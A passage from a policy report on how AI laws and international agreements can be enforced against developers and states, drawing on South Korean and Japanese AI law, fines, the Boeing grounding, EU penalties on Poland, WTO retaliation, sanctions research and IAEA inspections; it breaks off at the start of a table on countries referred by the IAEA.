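South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell people when they are using generative AI and to label realistic synthetic images, video and audio. Developers of the largest systems must also assess and manage risks. One criterion for these systems is training with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold California uses.

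The Ministry of Science and ICT can order a company to correct a breach or suspend the conduct. Yet the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,300, and the government intends to impose fines only when companies ignore its orders, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) adds that a company can also be liable for refusing an inspection or failing to appoint a local representative. A foreign company may need such a representative if its annual revenue is at least 1 trillion won. At that threshold, the maximum fine is

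30 million won ÷ 1 trillion won = 0.003 per cent of annual revenue,

or about sixteen minutes of sales. Employing the representative might well cost more than paying the fine.

The ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

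The government says the delay is meant to encourage compliance rather than punish companies, and to give the industry basic rules without slowing innovation. Companies do seem to need the time. 조 (2026) reported in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that the law's help desk had received 461 online queries by late September, 212 of them about transparency. But the delay protects companies that train frontier models as much as start-ups that are unsure of the rules, even though frontier developers have plenty of lawyers.

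Japan's AI law, which parliament passed in May 2025, has no penalties. Companies must make reasonable efforts to cooperate with the government but have no specific hard obligations, as Clifford Chance (2025) noted of the bill. The government can investigate harmful uses, advise a company on how to fix them and publicly name malicious actors, according to IAPP's *Japan passes innovation-focused AI governance bill*. The government can still punish some of the same conduct under privacy, copyright or defamation law.

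In early 2024 the Japanese government favoured stricter regulation, but it now wants Japan to become the world's "most AI-friendly country". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute attributes the change to a growing belief among major countries that strict rules hold back innovation, and to Japan's fear of falling behind. The lighter approach also reflects a legal tradition in which Japanese regulators often treat administrative penalties as a last resort and expect companies to follow official guidance.

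That expectation is most plausible for Japanese companies, which deal with the same ministries year after year and fear for their reputation at home, but most frontier developers are foreign. During the Grok episode, the Japanese government asked X to improve its safeguards and said it would consider legal measures if X did not, but it could not threaten a penalty under the AI law.

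## How well do national orders and penalties work, and where does their reach end?

Few governments have used an AI law against a frontier developer, so most of the evidence on orders and penalties comes from older industries. Modest fines sharply reduced water pollution by American paper mills, including mills that had paid no fine. Ireland has imposed billions of euros in privacy fines, but companies have paid less than half of 1 per cent of the total. The US government grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months, even though the country depends on the company. Only some of this evidence applies to AI, partly because a model, unlike an aircraft, is easy to copy.

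### Do fines change what companies do?

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied 217 large US pulp, paper and paperboard mills, which had to report their discharges every month. Between 1988 and 1996 the mills exceeded their limits on two common pollutants 423 times, and regulators responded with only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

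The two economists estimated how the chance of a violation changed after a regulator fined any mill in the state, controlling for differences between mills, the season, production and inspections. A fine reduced violations across the state by 64 per cent in the first year and about 27 per cent in the second. In the first year, mills that were not fined improved almost as much as the one that was.

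Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation. Mill operators do not know how strict their regulator is, so they learn from what happens to neighbouring mills. In Becker's terms, one fine raises every operator's estimate of the probability of a penalty. The size of the fine mattered much less, since a fine 1 per cent larger reduced violations by only about 0.11 per cent. Formal notices and administrative orders that carried no monetary penalty had no detectable effect. An extra inspection reduced violations, but far less than an extra fine did.

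Compliance was already high, with only about two mills in a hundred violating their limits in an average month. The mills also had little to gain from violations, which saved them some treatment costs. Releasing a frontier model early could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so a $48,000 fine would not matter. The reputation effect is more likely to apply to AI, because the few frontier developers watch one another closely and would all notice a first fine. The European Commission's questions since August look more like the notices that had no effect on the mills. The study covered mostly notices and orders to comply among its non-monetary sanctions, not closures, so it is not evidence against halt orders.

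Large companies may also respond to enforcement differently from smaller ones. *When and Why Do Plants Comply?* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005) found that mills owned by larger firms reacted less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions.

Research on corporate crime in general is less encouraging. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and mixtures of these. Of the single approaches, only regulatory policy significantly deterred offences by companies, and even this result varied with the type of study. Schell-Busey and colleagues see a parallel with responsive regulation, the approach behind Ayres and Braithwaite's ladder. Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) praised the review's diligence but noted that the available studies were too limited for most of its tests.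 The research organisation 3ie has low confidence in the review.

The paper mill study's finding could still hold, because the review averages over very different offences and an effect can exist without reaching statistical significance. But the review gives good reason not to assume that what worked on water pollution, where instruments measure breaches every month, will work on every kind of corporate misconduct.

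### Fines that companies have not paid

Ireland's Data Protection Commission handles many of Europe's biggest privacy cases because Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn have their European headquarters there. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, a table last updated in April 2026, it had imposed just over €4 billion and collected about €20 million. One fine on Meta accounts for €17 million of that. The table lists twelve fines above €1 million, and that Meta fine is the only one of them that the regulator has collected. By September the total had risen to about €4.5 billion, with barely €20 million paid, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). The share collected is therefore

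€20 million ÷ €4.5 billion = 0.44 per cent.

Under Irish procedure, a fine does not become payable until a court confirms it, and the regulator cannot collect while an appeal is pending. Large companies appeal, while colleges, councils and small firms tend to pay. LinkedIn was fined €310 million in October 2024, and in 2026 the courts were still dealing with preliminary issues in its challenge (The Irish Times, *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge*, 2026). Google has also gone to court over a €403 million fine for its use of location data (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026).

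Delay makes a fine cheaper. Suppose a company expects to pay €400 million in five years, with no interest added, and can earn 8 per cent a year on its money until then. In today's money the fine costs

€400 million ÷ 1.08⁵ ≈ €272 million,

about a third less. If the company also has some chance of winning its appeal, the expected cost is lower still.

An unpaid fine still has some effect. Meta's Irish arm has set aside €4 billion for data breach fines, so it evidently expects that it may have to pay (The Irish Times, *Meta’s Irish arm sets aside €4bn to deal with data breach fines*, 2026). In June 2026 Ireland's High Court upheld a €530 million fine on TikTok for sending European users' data to China, but told the regulator to reconsider its order suspending the transfers (Stanciuc, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*, 2026). TikTok can continue the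 transfers in the meantime, which matters more to its business than the fine.

The Irish figures are a poor guide to fines under the EU's AI Act, because an appeal does not automatically suspend a decision by the European Commission. The Commission also has a record of pursuing large cases to the end. In July 2026 Google lost its challenge to a €4.1 billion antitrust fine (Foo and Kar-Gupta, 2026, *Google loses fight against record €4.1 billion EU antitrust fine*). But the Commission had imposed that fine in 2018, and AI can change a great deal in eight years.

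### Halting a company that the country needs

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has grounded Boeing aircraft and limited the company's output, even though Boeing is one of the world's two main makers of large passenger jets and a major supplier to the US military.

Two 737 MAX jets crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people (Fortune, 2020). The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. China and the European Union had already done so. The FAA used a power to act when the head of the agency finds an emergency related to air safety (FAA, 2020).

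Levin (2020) describes the 20-month grounding of the 737 MAX as the longest of any jetliner in US history. The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, but airlines still had to complete the repairs listed in a binding directive (FAA, *737 MAX Timeline*, 2022). Pilots also needed new training.

The grounding cost Boeing far more than most fines would have. In January 2020 the company reported its first annual loss since 1997 and expected the grounding to cost more than $18 billion in total, including compensation for airlines (Fortune, 2020). That total is more than half of the commercial aircraft division's 2019 revenue of $32.3 billion (Boeing, 2021). Deliveries fell from 380 aircraft in 2019 to 157 in 2020, though the pandemic was partly responsible.

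The grounding kept passengers off a dangerous aircraft until Boeing had corrected the design, but it did less to change how Boeing built aircraft. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day, and its auditors then found faults in Boeing's manufacturing controls and parts handling. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) show that the agency was still pressing Boeing to develop a safety management system it had committed to in 2019.

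This time the FAA also limited production, letting Boeing continue building the MAX at its existing rate but refusing any increase. Insinna, Shepardson and Barrington (2024) call this intervention unprecedented in *FAA halt to Boeing MAX production expansion to hit airlines, suppliers*. The FAA placed more inspectors in the factories, gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan and met with the company weekly to review its progress. After further inspections, it raised the limit from 38 aircraft a month to 42 in October 2025 (Yamat and Funk, 2025) and to 47 in May 2026 (AviationPros). In November 2026 Boeing still had to pass an audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new production line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

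It is hard to tell how much the cap itself achieved. Boeing expected in its *2024 annual report* to reach 38 aircraft a month only later in 2025, so for more than a year it was building fewer than the limit allowed. The inspections may have mattered more. But the MAX was sold out until the end of the decade, so Boeing had a strong reason to earn a higher limit. Going from 38 to 47 a month means 108 more aircraft a year.

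A cap is also easier for a government to impose on a company it needs, because customers keep receiving the product. An AI regulator could likewise leave a developer's current models on sale but refuse larger training runs or wider releases until the company passed an audit. Both Boeing interventions came after an accident, however, which may be too late for AI.

### Services, training runs and copies

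The FAA certifies each new 737 MAX individually, and an airline cannot hide or copy one. With AI, officials may want to stop three different things.

| What officials want to stop | Legal means | Physical means |
|---|---|---|
| A service | An order to the company or, if it refuses, to app stores and internet providers | Shutting off access to the company's servers |
| A training run | A power over development as well as sale, covering saved copies | Cutting off the chips or electricity at the data centre |
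| A model that others already hold | Orders to every known holder and every site that hosts the weights | Finding and deleting each copy |

Services are the easiest to stop. Anthropic switched off two models within hours of the June 2026 order, and anyone could check by trying to use them. If a foreign company refuses to comply, officials can have its service blocked in their own country, though some users will get around the block.

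Officials can stop a training run only if they know about it. A large run takes weeks or months and uses thousands of chips, so officials have time to act and a building to inspect. They can also send the order to the data centre's owner, which may be more cooperative than the developer. But developers save their progress regularly and can resume from the last saved copy, possibly somewhere else. An effective order would have to cover those copies and the developer's other sites. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 clearly gives officials the power to issue such an order.

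A government cannot effectively recall a model once other people have copies of it. Car owners bring in a faulty car because they want it repaired, but someone who has downloaded a model has no such reason to give it up. The US Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders were practical because each required a known company to destroy its own models.

### Weak points in national enforcement

A developer can do harm with a model it never sells, as the Hugging Face hack showed, yet EU and Chinese rules largely exempt such models. Legislators can close this gap by regulating development and internal use, just as environmental law limits a paper mill's discharges whether or not it sells any paper. California has made a start by requiring summaries of the risks from internal models. Internal models are harder to detect than a mill's discharges, however. Inspectors can sample what comes out of a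 fixed pipe, but a regulator may learn of an internal model only from the developer, its employees or the company that rents it computing power.

Published or stolen weights are harder to control. The best approach is to require strong security beforehand and, for the most dangerous models, approval before publication. After a release, officials can order hosting sites to remove the files and cloud companies to refuse to run them. This would limit large-scale use of the biggest models, which need expensive hardware, but would do little about small models or a foreign government with its own data centres.

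Officials may hesitate to act against a developer they depend on, especially if the armed forces or hospitals use its models. The Boeing cases suggest that enforcement is still possible under such dependence, but that narrow measures become more attractive. AI customers have more choice than airlines do, since at least six companies develop frontier models. They would lose that advantage if one company's models became far better than the rest, or if agencies built their systems around a single model. Governments could reduce the risk of depending on one developer by keeping a second supplier ready.

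Regulators, including the EU's AI Office, are also short of staff and evidence. Governments can address the lack of evidence by making companies produce it. American paper mills measure their own pollution, and employees who deliberately falsify the reports can go to prison. Shimshack and Ward tested whether mills reported different emissions when an inspector was present and found no sign of systematic cheating. An AI law could make named executives similarly liable for false test results.

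Regulators can also put the burden of proof on the company. The FAA kept the 737 MAX grounded until it was satisfied that the aircraft was safe, so any remaining doubt counted against Boeing. This approach would delay some harmless AI models. It also works less well without an agreed test, and nobody can yet measure a model's danger as reliably as a laboratory measures pollutants in water. A developer could honestly report the results of a test that had missed the problem.

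A government that can stop a dangerous model can use the same power to punish a company it dislikes, and the order against Anthropic raised suspicions of this. A better law would state what triggers an order, require written reasons and set an end date. Judges also need to rule quickly. An order that had to wait for a court's approval, as Irish fines do, would come too late in an emergency. It could instead take effect at once and lapse unless a judge confirmed it within a few weeks. Even then, judges might defer to secret evidence about national security, and the company would lose some business before the ruling.

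Finally, a developer can move to a country with looser rules. Earlier research reviewed by Shimshack and Ward found that companies shifted production towards American states with looser environmental rules. Moving a frontier developer abroad is harder, because it needs huge data centres, a lot of electricity and specialised staff. Its home government can also restrict exports of chips and weights. Countries that it leaves can still set conditions for access to their markets. For example, under the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2022), the agency could keep foreign-registered aircraft out of US airspace if their own authorities did not require equivalent safety. But a country's regulators have little power over a developer that can do without customers there and has a host government willing to protect it.

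## Can one state compel another?

If a government protects a developer that breaks the rules, other countries have to put pressure on that government, and there is no international police force to help them. International law lets a wronged state suspend some of its obligations to the offender. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the decision. The strongest enforcement between states is inside the European Union, which has deducted more than half a billion euros in penalties from payments due to Poland. Elsewhere the record is much weaker, with economic sanctions succeeding about a third of the time by one well-known count and less than 5 per cent of the time by another.

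### What a wronged state may do

A few international rules, such as the ban on using chemical weapons, are customary law and bind even states that have not signed a treaty. No such rule covers the training of AI models, so a state would have to accept a rule before being bound by it. A treaty on AI would have to regulate private companies through their governments. Arms control treaties do this by requiring members to ban the prohibited conduct in national law, as Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues explain. Without such a duty, a state is not normally responsible for what a private firm does unless it directs the firm.

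A state that breaks an obligation must stop and must repair the harm. If it refuses, the injured state can respond with acts that are unfriendly but lawful, such as ending voluntary aid or limiting diplomatic contacts. After a serious breach of a treaty, it may be able to suspend or end the treaty. It can also take a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make the offender return to its obligations. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions:

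- The other state must really have broken an obligation. A state that acts on a mistaken accusation is itself responsible for breaking the law.
- The injured state must first demand compliance and must offer to negotiate.
- It cannot use force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with the safety of diplomats.
- The response must be proportionate to the injury.
- It must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.
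- The injured state must suspend it once the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides.

These articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat much of their content as existing law. The UN General Assembly took note of them in December 2001 and commended them to governments (Tams 2002).

In a 1978 airline dispute, France would not let an American airline switch to a smaller aircraft in London on its flights from the US west coast to Paris. The United States responded by ordering the suspension of Air France's flights to Los Angeles. An arbitration tribunal accepted this countermeasure as proportionate, although it was harsher than the original breach. When Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia diverted the river. The International Court of Justice ruled that this was disproportionate, even though Hungary had broken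 the treaty.

The commission described countermeasures as "a form of inducement, not punishment". An injured state therefore cannot use them to punish one state as a deterrent to others, though such penalties are sometimes optimal in Becker's model of enforcement. The injured state also decides for itself, at least at first, whether a breach has occurred. The commission acknowledged that inequality between states makes abuse more likely. Fiji could lawfully suspend a concession to the United States, but doing so would have little effect.

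It is also unclear who could retaliate if a country broke a rule meant to protect the whole world but injured no state in particular. In 2001 the commission called countermeasures by uninjured states controversial and left open whether they were lawful. Western governments went further after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, freezing roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves although Russia had not attacked them. Many lawyers defend the freeze as a countermeasure on Ukraine's behalf, but the law is still unsettled.

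### The World Court and the Security Council

The International Court of Justice settles legal disputes between states, but only if they have accepted its jurisdiction, either in advance or for the particular case. Article 94 of the UN Charter commits every member to obey the Court's judgments in cases to which that member is a party. If the losing state doesn't obey, the other state can go to the Security Council, which may recommend or order measures to enforce the judgment but doesn't have to.

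States do comply with many of the Court's judgments. In February 1994 the Court awarded Chad the Aouzou Strip, a piece of the Sahara that Libya had occupied for two decades. Libya withdrew its troops by the end of May. The two governments had agreed to take the dispute to the Court, which suggests that Libya was already prepared to accept a loss.

In *Nicaragua v. United States*, filed in 1984, Nicaragua challenged American support for the Contra rebels and the mining of its harbours. When the International Court of Justice decided it had jurisdiction, the United States stopped taking part and withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's authority. In June 1986 the judges ruled that the United States had broken international law and owed reparations. Nicaragua took the judgment to the Security Council, where eleven of the fifteen members voted in October for a resolution calling for full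 compliance. Three abstained, and the United States vetoed it. The General Assembly then urged compliance by 94 votes to 3, but it could not enforce the judgment. A new Nicaraguan government, on better terms with Washington, dropped the case in 1991, and the United States never paid.

The UN Security Council's own powers are the nearest thing to a world government's. Once it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets it order sanctions that all UN members must apply, or authorise military force. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States.

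When its permanent members agree, the UN Security Council can act forcefully against a state. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq and then authorised the war that drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. But the sanctions continued after the war and contributed to a humanitarian catastrophe in Iraq. Since then the Council has preferred targeted sanctions, such as travel bans and asset freezes, which spare civilians but also put less pressure on a government.

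A veto can also end enforcement that has already begun. In 2017 Russia blocked the renewal of a team that had identified the Syrian government as responsible for chemical attacks, and in 2024 it ended the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention got around the first veto in 2018 by creating a new investigation team through a majority vote, though only the Council could have imposed sanctions on Syria that bound every country.

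The veto is an unusually direct obstacle for AI because the two leading AI countries, the United States and China, both hold one. The UN Security Council could in principle order a smaller country to shut down a dangerous project, but such a project is most likely in one of these two countries, and either could veto an order against itself.

### How the EU collects fines from its members

EU countries have given up the right to take countermeasures against one another over breaches of EU law. Instead, the European Commission or another member can sue the country in the Court of Justice, and no member government can refuse the Court's jurisdiction. If a country ignores a judgment, the Commission can sue again and ask for a fine. The Court can also impose daily penalties on a country that ignores an interim order issued while a case is in progress.

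Poland tested this system in 2021. In July the Court ordered it to suspend a disciplinary chamber that could punish judges and was not clearly independent of politicians. Poland did not, so the Court imposed a penalty of €1 million a day from 3 November. Poland passed a law closing the chamber, which took effect on 15 July 2022. The Court decided in April 2023 that this met most of its demands, and halved the penalty from then on, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The 2019 reform of the Polish judicial system* (2025). The penalty stopped when the Court gave its final judgment on 5 June. The total was

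534 days × €1 million + 45 days × €0.5 million = €556.5 million,

which matches the €556 million that Polskie Radio (2025) reported.

Poland refused to pay the fines, so the Commission deducted them from the EU budget money it owed Poland. Poland challenged the deductions for the period after it closed the chamber, which came to €320.2 million with interest, and lost in February 2025. It appealed, and the Court of Justice heard the case in September 2026.

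The fine probably influenced Poland a good deal less than the EU money withheld at the same time. By the time the chamber closed, Poland had run up 254 days of penalties, or €254 million. At that rate the fine came to €365 million a year, about 0.06 per cent of the Polish economy. The Commission was also withholding Poland's share of the EU's Covid recovery fund, worth about €35 billion in grants and loans, or about 96 years of daily fines. Courthouse News reports that Poland gave in after Brussels refused to hand over those billions. Even then Poland complied only in part, and it did not set about ending the wider dispute until its government changed in December 2023.

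A second Polish case is closer to one state compelling another. The Czech Republic sued Poland at the Court of Justice of the European Union for extending the licence of the Turów coal mine, near the Czech border, without an environmental assessment. In May 2021 the Court ordered Poland to stop mining. Poland kept mining, and from September it owed €500,000 a day. The two countries settled in February 2022, and by then Poland owed about €68.5 million. Poland argued that the settlement cancelled the debt, but the Court disagreed (*The Court of Justice dismisses Poland's appeal*, 2026). If a settlement could cancel past penalties, a government could ignore an order for months and then avoid the fine by settling.

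The order failed to close the mine, though the mounting bill may have encouraged Poland to settle. Poland is now suing the EU for damages over the original orders. Verfassungsblog's *Poland Tests EU Law Again* (2026) criticises the Court for letting a single judge make both decisions with no appeal, and doubts that urgency justified this, since the orders took 83 and 105 days.

Hungary shows how long a determined government can hold out. In June 2024 the Court fined it €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring a 2020 judgment on the treatment of asylum seekers, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Asylum policy* (2024). By July 2026 the total was almost €1 billion. Péter Magyar, who became prime minister after winning the April election, promised to resolve the dispute quickly but wanted to keep strict border controls. *Hungary's Magyar demands migration fine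 refund from EU* (Zsiros, 2026) reports that he asked for the money back and pointed out that the EU's next budget needs every member's approval. In early December a member of parliament from his party said a deal to end the fine could be close, according to Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines* (2026).

The EU can reliably collect its fines because its court does not need the defendant's consent and its executive holds money that the defendant is owed. It is less reliable at getting governments to obey, especially when their voters support the breach. The arrangement also depends on countries wanting to stay, because a country that leaves escapes most of these powers, though it gives up the EU's market and funds.

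### Retaliation at the World Trade Organization

The WTO has no money to withhold from a member, so the winner of a dispute has to rely on retaliation. A long dispute over Spanish olives shows how effective retaliation is.

In August 2018 the United States imposed duties of between 30 and 44 per cent on ripe olives from Spain, arguing that subsidies and unfairly low prices were hurting American growers. Spain's exports of these olives to the United States had been worth about €67 million a year. By November 2021 they had fallen by almost 60 per cent, or roughly €40 million a year, according to EU Reporter's *EU wins WTO case over US duties on Spanish olives* (2021). The EU won its WTO case that month, but the duties remained in place, and the EU eventually asked for permission to retaliate.

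Under WTO rules, retaliation must be equivalent to the harm caused by the breach, so the two sides argued over the amount before an arbitrator. The EU asked for $33.5 million a year. The American trade office, USTR, objected in its *U.S. Opening Statement at the Meeting of the Arbitrator with the Parties* (2025) that the EU's estimate assumed the United States could never have brought its duties into line with the rules. USTR's main position was that the correct figure was zero, and it put the harm at no more than $6.15 million. The arbitrator settled on $13.64 million, about 41 per cent of the EU's request. WTO members authorised retaliation up to that amount on 19 December 2025.

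More than seven years had passed since the duties began, and WTO retaliation covers only continuing harm. If the damage had been $13.64 million in each of those years, Spain's growers would have lost about $100 million that nobody had to repay. In Becker's terms, the penalty is far too small to deter, because it never exceeds the harm and starts only after years of litigation. The EU would also hurt its own importers by raising tariffs on American goods.

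Larger threats have worked better. In December 2003 President George W. Bush lifted tariffs on imported steel after the United States lost at the WTO. The EU had been days away from imposing duties on about $2.2 billion of American exports, and had chosen products from politically important states, such as citrus fruit from Florida. Bush said the tariffs had done their job, but the timing suggests the threat mattered. Few WTO members can retaliate like this, because it requires a market that the other country's exporters cannot easily replace.

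The system also depended on a court that no longer functions. The Appellate Body, which hears appeals on points of law, should have seven judges and needs three to hear a case. WTO members appoint the judges by consensus, so a single country can block an appointment. The United States blocked appointments until, in December 2019, the body could no longer hear new appeals. A WTO panel's ruling does not take effect while an appeal is pending, so a losing country can now delay it indefinitely by appealing to the empty court. The olive dispute ended only because the United States had not filed such an appeal.

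The United States argues that the judges invented rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Some other governments shared parts of this complaint, but most members want the court back. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, according to WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again.

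The United States has also used the gap. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reports that in February the United States appealed a ruling against some of its clean energy tax credits, in a case China had brought. The EU, which supports the system and complains about the paralysis, did the same in November 2025 after losing to Indonesia over steel, according to Third World Network.

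Some WTO members, including the EU and China, have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration. This has saved part of the system, but the United States has not joined. At the November meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on new American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent. The United States can delay the panel only briefly, but if it loses, it can appeal to the WTO's highest court, which has no judges. For a quarter of a century the WTO was probably the most effective worldwide means of settling disputes between states, yet one powerful member could disable that court by withholding consent.

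### How often economic sanctions work

Governments can also cut off trade or finance without going through a court. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by the economist Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, has the best-known count of how often such sanctions work. It scores each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the sanctioning country wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplies the two scores and counts 9 or more as a success. In the 1990 edition, 40 of 115 cases were successes, about a third. The 2007 edition covered 204 cases and found almost the same rate.

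The political scientist Robert Pape went through the 40 successes in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five:

| Pape's verdict on the 40 successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Force, or the threat of it, settled the dispute | 18 |
| The target made no real concession | 8 |
| The case was not one of economic sanctions for a political goal | 6 |
| The evidence did not settle the matter | 3 |
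| Sanctions succeeded | 5 |

Pape's figure of five out of 115 is about 4 per cent. Much of the disagreement arises because Pape asked whether sanctions can replace force, while Hufbauer and his colleagues asked whether they contribute to a result alongside other pressure. Pape's test is the right one for a government that has ruled out war, but his figure is too pessimistic as a general measure of sanctions because governments rarely use them alone.

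Newer data do not give a single success rate either. Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho found in *Targeted Sanctions* (2016) that UN targeted sanctions changed the target's behaviour in only about a tenth of the episodes they studied. The sanctions limited what the target could do, or sent an effective signal, in a little over a quarter. The Global Sanctions Data Base, which Gabriel Felbermayr and colleagues introduced in 2020 with 729 cases since 1950, shows the success rate rising until 1995 and falling afterwards.

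All these counts start when a government imposes sanctions, so they leave out some of the best results. A country that expects to give in may do so when threatened, as Bush arguably did over steel. Sanctions also work less often when the demand is harder to meet. In the 2007 edition, they achieved about half of the modest policy changes that governments sought, but less than a third of the more ambitious ones. A government that saw advanced AI as vital to its security would be very hard to compel. Sanctions might still slow its AI development by denying it chips or money, even if it never agreed to stop.

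### Cooperation without a ruler

States can keep an agreement without a court or police if each expects the others to stop cooperating once it cheats. Game theorists model this as a game that two players repeat indefinitely. In each round, a state receives T if it cheats while the other complies, R if both comply and P if both cheat. T is the largest of the three and P the smallest. Each state weights the next round by δ, a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a gain in the next round is worth 90 per cent of the same gain in this round. A state may have a low δ because it is impatient or doubts that the agreement will last.

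Suppose that the other side discovers cheating after k rounds and then stops complying for good. The cheater gets T for k rounds and P in every round after that. Adding up the discounted payoffs and dropping a common factor, complying is at least as good as cheating if

R ≥ T(1 − δ^k) + P × δ^k,

which rearranges to

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) made the payoffs T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1 famous, and they give a right-hand side of 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. If the other side detects a violation after one round, the state complies as long as δ is at least 0.5, so even a rather impatient government would keep its word. If detection takes four rounds, δ must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, or about 0.84.

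Now let the prize for cheating alone be much larger, say T = 101. The right-hand side becomes 98 ÷ 100 = 0.98.

| Payoff from cheating alone | Lowest δ if detection takes 1 round | Lowest δ if it takes 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| T = 5 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| T = 101 | 0.98 | 0.995 |

A government with a δ of 0.9 would resist the smaller temptation even if its cheating stayed hidden for six rounds, but it would give in to the larger temptation even if the other side caught it after one. If rounds are annual, a government would need to value next year almost as highly as this year to resist the larger temptation. Few governments are that patient or that sure an agreement will survive.

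In some ways, the model overstates how well real enforcement works. It assumes that punishment is permanent, whereas a lawful countermeasure has to stop when the offender complies again. The punisher's own payoff also falls from 3 to 1, so it has a reason to forgive. In practice, permanent punishment would be dangerous because one false alarm could end a useful agreement.

A more serious problem is the assumption that the cheater falls back to P once the others respond. This is reasonable for trade, where a country that loses access to a market goes on losing sales every year. It fails if the breach produces a lead that the others cannot take away. Let L be what the cheater receives in each round after they find out. L replaces P in the condition, which becomes

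δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − L).

If T = 5, R = 3 and the lead is worth L = 3, the right-hand side is 2 ÷ 2 = 1, and no government that discounts the future at all will comply. If L = 4, the right-hand side is 2, which δ^k can never reach. The cheater is better off after its punishment than it was under the agreement, however patient it is and however quickly the others respond.

A country that secretly trained an AI system able to speed up its own research might gain a lead of this kind, though nobody knows how long it would last. If rivals could catch up within a year or two, L would soon fall and the threat of lost cooperation would matter again. If they could not, they would have to discover the project before it produced the lead or take the lead away afterwards.

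## What can international inspectors do when a state cheats?

International inspectors can learn a great deal about what a state is doing, but they cannot force their way into a site or punish a government for keeping them out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Until June 2025, it knew the size of Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium almost to the kilogram. Then Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants, Iran barred inspectors from the plants, and by late 2026 the agency could not say where the uranium was. Chemical weapons inspectors concluded that Syria had gassed its own people, and their organisation took away Syria's vote in response. The treaty against biological weapons has no inspectors.

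### From a declaration to the Security Council

Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Under that agreement, the agency can legally require a state to declare its nuclear material and the design of its plants, and then to let the agency check both.

A rule called Code 3.1 determines when a state must declare a new plant. The original version allowed the state to wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The modified version requires it to provide design information as soon as it decides to build. According to IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi's report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran is the only country with significant nuclear activities under an NPT safeguards agreement that does not apply the modified version.

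At declared nuclear plants, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency weigh and sample material, check seals and cameras, and wipe surfaces for stray particles. The state can reject individual inspectors, but it cannot lawfully refuse inspections altogether. Inspectors have fewer rights elsewhere. The Additional Protocol, which the agency drew up in 1997 after missing a secret nuclear programme in Iraq, gives them access to more places, often at 24 hours' notice, but the agency can only ask a state to accept it.

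The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can request a special inspection of a suspicious site. If the state refuses, the agency's 35-country Board of Governors can declare that access is essential and urgent. The state is then legally bound to give access, but the agency cannot enforce this.

The Director General reports what the inspectors found, including any refusal of access, without needing anyone's permission. The Board then decides by majority vote whether the state's failures amount to non-compliance. No country has a veto, but politics still affects the vote. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea non-compliant, partly because the quantities were small and the country cooperated.

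After a breach is found, the agency's statute requires the Board to report it to the UN Security Council but sets no deadline. The Board can also cut off the agency's technical help. On the Board's recommendation, the General Conference, where all member countries vote, can suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds majority. Neither step would do much harm to a country with its own nuclear industry. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

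### The six countries referred so far

The Board has referred six countries. The times below run from the first strong evidence of a breach, except for Iran's second referral.

| Country | How the breach came to light | Time to referral | Consequence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
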